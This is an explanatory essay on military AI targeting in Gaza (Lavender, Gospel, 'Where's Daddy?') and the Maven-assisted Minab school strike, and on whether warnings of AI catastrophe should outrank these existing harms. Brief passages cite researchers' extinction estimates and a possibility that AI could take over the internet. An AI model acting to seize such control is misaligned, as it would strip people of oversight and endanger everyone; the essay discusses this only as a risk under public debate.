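# Appeals to Shared Humanity After AI-Enabled Violence, and Whether Hypothetical AI Harms Should Outrank Existing Ones

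## What is in dispute, and the terms used

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data and draw up lists of targets, and some weapons can pick out and attack a target without a person's approval. People have died in attacks that such systems helped to prepare. One response to those deaths is an appeal to shared humanity, a plea or argument that asks its audience to act on what they have in common with the victims as human beings. Another is the complaint that the best-known public warnings about AI concern a catastrophe that may never come and overlook the people already killed with its help.

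The complaint grew loud in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, replied in *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* that "the killer robots are already here" and that they help to kill because they follow human orders. Its main example was Lavender, an AI tool that Israel's army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham.

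These two statements do not contradict each other. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, arising from systems that improve themselves. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints both men's posts at length. The Nation grants that nobody can completely dismiss the researchers' fears, and wants governments to nationalise the AI companies and build an international system against proliferation. It also ran Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. So a person can believe both that AI may one day kill everyone and that it is helping to kill people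 now. The two camps mostly disagree about which of these deserves attention first.

Some critics go further and reject the prediction itself. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organisation Rand, who calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues nonetheless wrote that they could not rule such threats out. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from whether they deserve to come first, so an argument against one claim does not refute the other.

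The dispute is over what an appeal to shared humanity can achieve after AI-enabled violence, and whether hypothetical harms should ever outrank existing ones. Experiments can answer part of the first question by measuring whether people who hear such an appeal think or act differently. The other part is whether the appeal is a good argument. The second question depends on values, but also on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether concern about it takes anything away from the people whom AI harms today.

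### Existing and hypothetical harms

*AI-enabled violence* is physical violence in which an AI system helps to find, select, rank or attack the people or places struck. An air strike on a man whose name came from a Lavender list is an example. Radeljić (2026) also uses the phrase in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, arguing that journalists, officials and academics often obscure or normalise such violence. His list of targeting systems is broader, and includes Pegasus, which is spyware for phones, and Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. These fit the definition above only if their output helps someone to choose a person or place to strike.

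An *existing harm* is one that has happened or is happening, with victims who can in principle be named. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) names three, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested because of AI. The category is much broader than violence. In 2023, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, so the dispute is at least three years old. The columnist in the Los Angeles Times says the warnings crowd out issues such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. This breadth matters for the second question, because a reader might well accept that a possible extinction should wait until armies stop using AI to bomb families, but not that it should wait until governments have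 dealt with lost jobs.

A *hypothetical harm* is one that has not happened and may never happen, whatever its size or likelihood. Such a harm can be plausible and can come from existing AI, although people on both sides often take "hypothetical" to mean "far-fetched". The clearest case is a near miss that Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) retells from CNN, whose source said that AI "almost started a war". In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's output wrongly listed components of a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and military planes had taken off before officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

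Jacobin, a socialist magazine, counts this among AI's "currently existing dangers", which is fair in that the chatbot and the planes were real. But a danger can exist before any harm occurs. Nobody boarded the ship, and the war that might have followed remains a hypothetical harm, even though an ordinary chatbot of 2026 could have set it off. Anyone who dismisses all hypothetical harms has to dismiss this one too, and Jacobin surely doesn't want that.

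An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction. In a permanent collapse, people survive but can never recover what they lost, for instance because machines have taken control of the world for good. A war that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Existential harms are a subset of hypothetical harms, most of which are far less severe.

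The last of these terms is the *AI-risk essay*, a text for the general public whose main subject is catastrophe from AI more capable than today's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one days after Coxon's resignation. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and raised the possibility that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Such a takeover would be a grave hypothetical harm, though not by itself an existential one. Coxon's thread on X is close enough to count as well. A technical paper written for other researchers does not count, nor does an article about Gaza that mentions superintelligence in passing.

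### Software that proposes targets and weapons that choose them

The phrase "killer robots" runs together two kinds of system which differ in what a human being has to do before somebody dies.

A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. It analyses intelligence data and returns names, buildings or coordinates. An officer accepts or rejects what it proposes, and a pilot or gun crew then carries out the attack with an ordinary weapon. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on, and it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches target characteristics set beforehand. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous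 in this sense if the pilot makes the decisions about targeting and force.

Nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon centers on the phrase *select and engage*. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) takes the most commonly cited version from a US Department of Defense directive, updated in 2023, which covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses almost the same words for lethal autonomous weapons. Agreement on the wording has not settled which weapons count. *Meaningful Human Command* finds no universally accepted test for calling a system fully autonomous, and describes autonomy as a matter of degree. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a group of government experts working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did agree on a definition, but only for lethal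 autonomous weapons.

That paper also points out two consequences of the usual definition that a newcomer would probably not expect. First, the definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, because it depends on whether the weapon needs a person's go-ahead. Second, read literally, it covers human soldiers, who also select and engage targets without further input and form part of a larger military system. The paper rejects this reading because a term that covered soldiers would be useless for regulating weapons.

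Autonomy and AI also do not always occur together. According to Anews, some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI at all, so an attack by one of them is not AI-enabled violence. An air strike that begins with a ranked list from an AI decision-support system is AI-enabled, even if people approve the target, fly the aircraft and release the bomb.

By these definitions Lavender is a decision-support system, since it produced lists and soldiers carried out the attacks. So is Maven, a tool from the American company Palantir that US forces used in choosing targets before the strike that killed scores of schoolgirls at Minab in Iran. The Nation's use of "killer robots" for Gaza is therefore figurative. The distinction matters in practice because the diplomats negotiating over weapons in Geneva are discussing autonomous ones, and a treaty banning all of those would not change the legal status of Lavender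 or Maven.

The word "formally" also matters in the definition. Jacobin, citing Bloomberg, writes that staff at US Central Command cut hours of work on targets to a few minutes by feeding the intelligence into Maven, and wrongly assumed that the tool would flag any errors. People still formally made the decision, but they may have used little judgement. The less judgement people use, the closer a decision-support system comes in practice to a weapon that picks its own targets. Critics disagree about where the fault lies in such cases. The Nation blames people who give murderous orders to machines that carry them out, whereas Jacobin puts more of the blame on error-ridden technology that people trust too much.

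### The two senses of "humanity"

Much of the dispute depends on what "humanity" means. It can mean the human species, including everyone alive now and perhaps everyone who will live. In this sense humanity has a size and a future, and it could end. "Humanity" can also mean the quality of being human and whatever a person is owed because of it. Every person has this quality in full, so it does not grow or shrink with the population. A bomber pilot can ignore it in the people below, and a newspaper reader can fail to notice it.

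AI-risk essays and the warnings around them nearly always use the first sense. The Los Angeles Times relays reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale refers to "existential risks to humanity". Coxon told an interviewer that his colleagues expect a "crunch time for humanity" in the next year or two. Pollsters use this sense too. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor, who found that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

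After an attack people need the other sense. Compare two sentences:

- If companies build superintelligence carelessly, humanity may not survive it.
- The girl who died in that strike had the same humanity as the people who read about her.

Someone can sincerely believe the first sentence and devote a career to it without once thinking of the girl. Her death brings the species no closer to extinction, so a person who watches only for extinction has no reason to notice it. This position is consistent, but it leaves her out, and that omission angers the critics. A person who grieves for the girl may also give no thought to whether anyone will be alive in a hundred years.

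Both senses can also appear in one sentence. Franzen, a technology journalist, says he worries less about AI "killing all of humanity" than about people who use it to oppress, hurt and kill "their fellow humans". The first phrase refers to all people, while "fellow" relates the victims to the people who harm them and, by extension, to the reader. Other uses are harder to classify. When countries failed in Geneva to agree on talks about a binding treaty, the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She may have meant the species, the regard that people owe one another in war, or both, and listeners can choose the meaning they find more alarming.

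The two questions belong together because critics of AI-risk essays often build their case on the second sense. In These Times' *AI Is Already Being Used to Kill Palestinians in Gaza* complains that the executives and thinkers who warned of an existential threat are "notably silent" on the use of today's AI "to kill and maim". AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* says that "human life is explicitly at stake" in target selection of the kind used in Gaza. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in facial recognition, takes her opponents' term for a threat to the whole species and applies it to harms that can happen to one person. When Strickland asked her in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* whether superintelligence endangers the species, she replied that the "x-risk" that concerns her is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed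 by AI systems. She had in mind autonomous weapons, and also slower deaths from lack of health care or housing.

This argument about priorities appeals to shared humanity, so its strength depends partly on how good such appeals are. If they seldom move anyone, the critics have a weaker tool than they suppose, and even if they do, the critics still have to show that they support putting existing harms first. The Markup prints a sentence about victims of false arrest whose names may never make headlines "but whose lives matter all the same". This claim of equality counts against anyone who treats present victims as negligible, but the people whom a future catastrophe would kill would be equally human, and there could be billions of them. To put present victims first, a critic needs some further reason, perhaps that their deaths are certain, that we know who they are, or that particular people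 are responsible and could stop.

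## How AI systems take part in killing: Gaza and Minab

Armed forces call the steps leading to an attack the *kill chain*. The New Indian Express lists these steps as intelligence, target identification, review and authorisation, and the launch of a weapon. In both Gaza and Minab, AI software was used mainly near the start of the chain, while people approved and carried out the attacks.

### From data to strike

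Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals yield more data than analysts can read, so software gathers it in one place. Palantir's Maven Smart System draws on more than 150 data sources, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, asked viewers of Democracy Now! to imagine "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots carry coordinates and a note of what is there. People supply many of these notes, some by hand and years earlier. If an analyst labels a building a barracks, the map keeps showing it as one until someone corrects the entry.

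The next step is to propose a target. For fixed sites, people do most of this work, compiling lists over many years in case of war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that military AI now helps mainly with unknown or moving targets, which nobody can list in advance. The software compares people, vehicles or buildings with a pattern and flags those that fit. Its typical mistake is to flag an innocent man because his phone records resemble a militant's. A list of fixed sites goes wrong when a site changes and nobody updates its entry.

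An army with more targets than missiles has to rank its targets. Commanders set the priorities, and software sorts the list accordingly and can suggest a munition for each target. The sorting doesn't check whether an entry is correct. It can even move a target up the list because of an error, since a school that the database lists as a naval base will rank high when commanders prioritize naval bases.

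Before a strike, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and targeteers (specialists who prepare targets for attack) review the proposal. These five reviewers provide separate chances to catch a mistake only if they look at different evidence. Suppose each would notice a given error half the time. If they work independently, all five miss it in about 3% of cases. If they all read only the same outdated entry, they will tend to miss the error together, in up to half of cases.

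A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to the coordinates its crew has entered and adds no further check on the target. Greater accuracy makes it more likely to destroy whatever is there.

### Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Israel's army used three such systems in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His best-known investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

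Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures as targets. Common Dreams reports that it can produce dozens of targets in a single day, and a former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people, and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

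Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. Before the army approved Lavender for wide use, an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was right 90% of the time, Ynetnews reports. One officer admitted that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads (2024). They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm he was male. The army also limited how many bystanders a strike could kill. +972 Magazine reported that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and approved more than 100 for some senior commanders.

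If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. A check of the target's sex could find few of them, because it would catch only women flagged by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could clear all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Because the third system directed attacks to the home, a mistake about one man could also kill his wife and children. The 90% accuracy figure calls for some caution, because the army measured it and it depends on whom the unit counted as a militant.

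The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the most damaging parts of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to a copy of an article in the AI Incident Database. In its full reply, the IDF accuses Hamas of placing fighters among civilians and says its own strikes hit only military targets and follow the rules of proportionality and precaution.

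These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes its rules while Abraham's sources describe what officers did under pressure. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds. The accounts do contradict each other on whether software estimated who was a militant. A database that only cross-references files makes no predictions to sample for accuracy, so if the reported sampling took place, the military's denial is misleading at best.

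Some of what has been reported no longer depends on Abraham's sources. The IDF had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Ynetnews notes that three Israeli intelligence officials separately told The New York Times that the security services run facial recognition in Gaza. RUSI, the British defence institute, was more guarded about the central claims. Nearly nine months into the war, its *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* said that outsiders could not fully judge the reports, including +972's, unless the IDF gave full access to its systems.

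### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths, though not as a final count. Cohen's CNN story *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that Iranian state media also gave the figure 168, but for children alone, with 14 adults killed as well. In March, TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* put the total at 175.

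The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Military Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on similar work by The Washington Post, dates the separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* adds that in the first three days of attacks, the only sites hit within five kilometres were the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound next door. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and the military apparently aimed at the school after mistaking it for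 part of the base.

An American analyst had noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the note went no further because the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had criticised the system in 2020. Reviewers looked at the building more than once, but nobody corrected the entry.

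The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a commercial image taken a year earlier, in 2018, that shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials used imagery older than the reports suggest, or their imagery showed these features and they did not recognise a school.

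Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, The New Indian Express reports, citing Bloomberg. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. IRGC naval sites ranked high because the corps' navy could disrupt shipping in the strait. The school, still listed as an IRGC facility, was entered into Maven with the other candidates and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

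Maven also contains Anthropic's Claude. Manson's sources called Claude central to the operations against Iran, but accounts of what it does vary. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. None of these reports attributes the school's place on the list to Claude in particular. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over the terms of use. Its chief executive, Amodei, opposed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons that run on unreliable AI, but supported lethal US operations within those limits. He is also one of the most prominent people warning about future AI, and his company's product is part of a targeting system in use today.

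Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut about 90% of the Pentagon staff who worked to reduce civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten to one, according to NDTV. No such specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike, and the rules did not require it. The rules also did not require *target vetting*, a separate check on the intelligence behind a target, and it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

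### People, software or both

Many people blamed AI within days. In March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. The compound was probably a *deliberate target*, which analysts had selected long before from satellite images and other intelligence. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

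That account came less than three weeks after the strike, and part of it described how the military usually builds its lists, not how it handled this site. Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom were familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to NDTV's report of the Bloomberg story, they cited old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. For example, they said some Centcom staff mistakenly believed that Maven would flag errors. Nobody has explained where the staff got this idea. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows a fault in its software.

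Both accounts trace the original mistake to people, but they differ over whether the software made other people less careful. Palantir's reply doesn't settle that, because a program can work exactly as its contract specifies while its users trust it to do something else. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing how people exercise judgement. Defense One (2026) takes the case as a sign that Maven helps staff produce targets faster than they can validate them.

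Misplaced trust in Maven is not the whole explanation either. Cohen writes that the military's databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", two sources told him, and this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places these warnings inside the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, some people went ahead despite warnings in the targeting system itself.

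The official inquiry might resolve the matter, but the Pentagon has not released it. An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April, and Centcom has kept it since. American practice also provides for a three-stage assessment after a strike, with the last stage covering all the relevant intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab, and Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official countered that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. On 23 October, EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. On the same day, the retired general David Petraeus gave his own assessment that AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision.

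The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and did not need to apportion blame between people and software to do so. It wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under either view, an attacker who relies on a bad database still has to check its target.

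Centcom responded to the strike by expanding AI's role. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from September, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building serves civilians. Centcom also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets. These changes partly provide the function that staff had wrongly assumed Maven already performed.

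Still, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a warning about a building may appear on an analyst's screen while the old entry remains in place for the next user, much as it did after 2019. A commander in a hurry can also override a new warning as easily as an old one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

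### Without the software, would the missiles still have hit the school?

The Minab strike could quite possibly have happened without AI. People had made the wrong entry years before the war, and everyone who reviewed the target reportedly had high confidence that it was military. An IRGC naval site beside the Strait of Hormuz would have interested planners with or without Maven, and a Tomahawk needs only coordinates. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" an attack on given coordinates and that AI was not the main problem.

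The case for the other answer is that without Maven's speed, staff could hardly have prepared more than 1,000 targets in a few days. A shorter list would have left more time to check each target, and perhaps for someone to look up the school online. But it would probably still have included the sites that commanders valued most, and the Minab compound seems to have been one of them. By Cooper's comparison, the United States also bombed Iraq in 2003 on more than half this scale without today's AI. A government that wanted a huge opening attack could have launched one anyway by using tired analysts instead of software.

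The software's role also depends on when officials added the school to the target list. They had been developing Iranian targets for years but reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to *Old intelligence and AI?*, an Independent story republished by Newswav. If the school was an older entry, the software probably changed little except the time available for checking it. The case against the software is stronger if the school was a late addition, because Maven's speed may explain why anyone added it at all. Public reporting doesn't establish when the school was added.

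On present evidence, the attack would probably have happened without AI if the haste, the old record and the disregard for warnings had remained. More time or one competent check would probably have prevented it, with or without AI. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Maven recommended the target, Minab still counts as AI-enabled violence, but that would not show that AI caused the deaths. Critics who cite the school as proof of what AI already does to people need to show that it did, and so far the evidence is thin.

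Gaza is a better example for them. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender produced the names itself rather than passing along an old mistake. Officers who had 20 seconds for each man could not have compiled a list of 37,000 by hand, so many of the people on it would probably never have become targets without the software. People still chose to accept a 10% error rate and to bomb homes. Lavender made it practical to act on that choice on a very large scale, which also bears on the moral objection to systematic killing.

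### Whether AI spares civilians

Defenders of military AI reply that it can make attacks more accurate and so save civilians. A Centcom spokesman told Manson that AI screens incoming data first, which frees analysts for verification. Albergotti compares the technology with self-driving cars, which he says cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although each crash attracts more attention. The argument has some force after Minab. A program that compares current satellite images with old ones, or checks a target's address against public listings, might well have saved the school, and it would run the same checks on the 900th target as on the first.

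The published figures give less support. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. An experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while rating its confidence at 90%. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the version of Maven that American forces used in 2026 may have been much better. They also measure how well a program recognises objects, not how many civilians die. RUSI thought that AI could improve targeting but judged that Israel had used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

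A proper test of the claim would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, for similar targets in similar places. Neither Centcom nor Albergotti offers such a comparison. Even if AI reduced civilian deaths per strike, total deaths could rise if it also made more strikes possible. If AI halved the civilian deaths in an average strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Albergotti concedes the point about volume and warns that automation could, in the worst case, "make deadly errors at scale".

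Accuracy in identifying militants does not measure how many civilians an attack kills. Even if Lavender had never mistaken a civilian for a militant, the army could still, under the reported rules, have bombed a junior fighter at home and killed 15 of his relatives and neighbours.

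## How an appeal to shared humanity argues, and the objections to it

Suppose someone wants to protest on behalf of those 15 relatives and neighbours. They could cite the laws of war, or warn that such strikes create more militants than they kill. If they appeal to shared humanity instead, the argument has three steps:

1. *Likeness.* The people in the building were human beings, as you are.
2. *Recognition.* You grasp what that means: they were frightened, they had plans for the next day, and others now miss them.
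3. *Reason to act.* You therefore have a reason to stop the killing, help the survivors or object.

Nobody disputes that people are biologically alike. That fact alone does little to persuade, because a man can know that the residents of a building are human without caring about it. Recognition has to make it matter to him. Whoever makes the appeal assumes that this will happen, and that he will then feel sympathy rather than pleasure at an enemy's suffering.

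The last step is incomplete, because "they were human" does not imply "you may not kill them" without another premise, for instance that nobody may kill a human being without a strong justification. Most armies accept that premise and claim to have the justification. The Israeli military, for example, says that its strikes obey the rule of proportionality, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. In saying so, it concedes that harm to bystanders matters. But an officer who approves 15 bystander deaths to kill one junior fighter could agree with all three steps and still say that killing the fighter justified those deaths. The appeal sets no numerical limit that would show he is wrong, but it does suggest a test, which is whether he would approve the same strike if the building were in his own city.

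A reason to act is also of little use to someone who cannot act on it. A pilot can turn back, and a citizen of the attacking country can pressure the government. A reader on another continent may only be able to give money or join a march.

### Russell and Einstein, Orwell, Rorty

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (July 1955) was a warning about the hydrogen bomb signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists. Russell had rehearsed the warning in a BBC talk the previous December, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The manifesto asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species", which the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* calls a kind of species awareness. It relies mainly on the species sense of "humanity",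 although its best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", can be read in both of the word's senses.

The manifesto appeals to a danger everyone shares, which is that they would all die. Its readers hardly need sympathy for others, since fear for themselves and their grandchildren would be enough. Yet the signatories doubted that even this would work. They thought that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract" and that people could scarcely imagine the danger to themselves and those they love. The most famous appeal to the whole species therefore admits that people find it hard to care about the species. The signatories also did not fully agree on what followed from the appeal. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added that everyone must agree to any limits on national sovereignty, and the geneticist Hermann Muller added that all sides must disarm in balance.

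This argument doesn't apply to Gaza or Minab. A reader in London runs no risk from Lavender, and the officers who use it run little, so anyone who pleads for its victims has to rely on sympathy. Critics who speak for present victims mostly can't appeal to their readers' self-interest. People who write AI-risk essays can, as Russell and Einstein could, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their readers too.

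The novelist George Orwell, who fought for the Spanish Republic against Franco, recognized an enemy's humanity without anyone appealing to him to do so. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) recalls creeping out one morning with another man to snipe at the enemy trench near Huesca. A soldier jumped out of the trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself", and Orwell didn't fire.

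Orwell claims little for the incident. He says he held his fire only partly because of the man's trousers, since he was also a poor shot and wanted to get back to his own trench while the enemy watched the planes. When he asks what the incident demonstrates, he answers "Nothing very much", because such things happen in every war. Recognizing a fellow human gave him a reason to spare one man at that moment, but he did not take it as a reason to stop fighting. In the same essay he argues that war is often the lesser evil and that in practice one cannot stay neutral.

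In his 1993 Oxford Amnesty Lecture, *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, the American philosopher Richard Rorty offered a method for producing such moments on purpose. Fernandes, in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, reduces his argument to three claims: we cannot justify human rights, reason is useless for promoting them, and we should put our effort into "sentimental education". Rorty began with reports of Serb guards torturing and killing Muslim prisoners in Bosnia. He argued that the killers did not think they were violating human rights because, in their own eyes, they were acting against "Muslims", not fellow human beings. A proof that every human being has rights would not have persuaded them, since they did not count their victims as human beings.

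Rorty's remedy was to tell long, sad stories. If someone asks why he should care about a stranger who is no relation and has disgusting habits, a useful answer describes what it is like to be far from home among people she doesn't know, or points out that her mother would grieve for her. These similarities are much smaller than belonging to the same species. The trousers in Orwell's story were a similarity of this kind, and they moved him in a way that the manifesto's signatories feared the word "mankind" could not move people.

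*The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* quotes a condition from the lecture: "Sentimental education only works on people who can relax long enough to listen." That excludes many people in a war. A story in Orwell's essay suggests the opposite. An officer wrongly accused a poor boy in Orwell's militia of stealing Orwell's cigars and ordered him to strip for a search, yet the boy later defended Orwell warmly in a quarrel. Orwell thought this could never have happened in safe, civilised life, and that the revolution had made people more generous. Both accounts can be true if danger brings people closer to their own side and makes them unwilling to listen to the other. In that case, an appeal across the front line is least likely to work during a war, when it matters most.

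Both sides also have sad stories, and Rorty's method gives no way to decide which to act on. The mother of a hostage or a dead soldier grieves too, and a government can tell her story to win support for the next air strike. People also feel too little sympathy for victims who are unattractive or very numerous, and these victims most need a rule that holds whatever anybody feels. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) concludes that sentimental education does not adequately answer present challenges to human rights, and considers combining Rorty's attention to feeling with an analysis of who is responsible.

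### A plea from August 2026

*The machines must not choose who dies* appeared on 13 August 2026 on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Owuamanam (2026), who wrote it, is training as a Jesuit priest and has worked with communities in Nigeria affected by armed conflict. He supports the pope's call to "disarm" AI and wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to target people. His argument combines three appeals that are easy to mistake for one.

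He appeals to conscience when he writes that the decision to end a life "requires a conscience", meaning an awareness of what is lost when someone is killed. A commander may authorise an autonomous weapon, but nobody chooses the particular death at the moment it happens, and the commander never has to "look the killing in the eye". This appeal concerns the person who kills. He appeals to every human being when he sets aside accuracy and reliability and asks "who we are as human beings and what we owe others". The victim's claim then rests only on being human.

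The third appeal is to the history of particular peoples, and it depends on specific names and places. Owuamanam writes "as an African and a humanitarian", and recalls the First Matabele War of 1893 in southern Africa, when the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, was used against people armed with spears and shields. The inequality in weapons led to massacres and then, he says, a century of domination. He calls autonomous weapons the "digital descendant" of that order and expects them to do the most harm to people who can neither build nor counter them.

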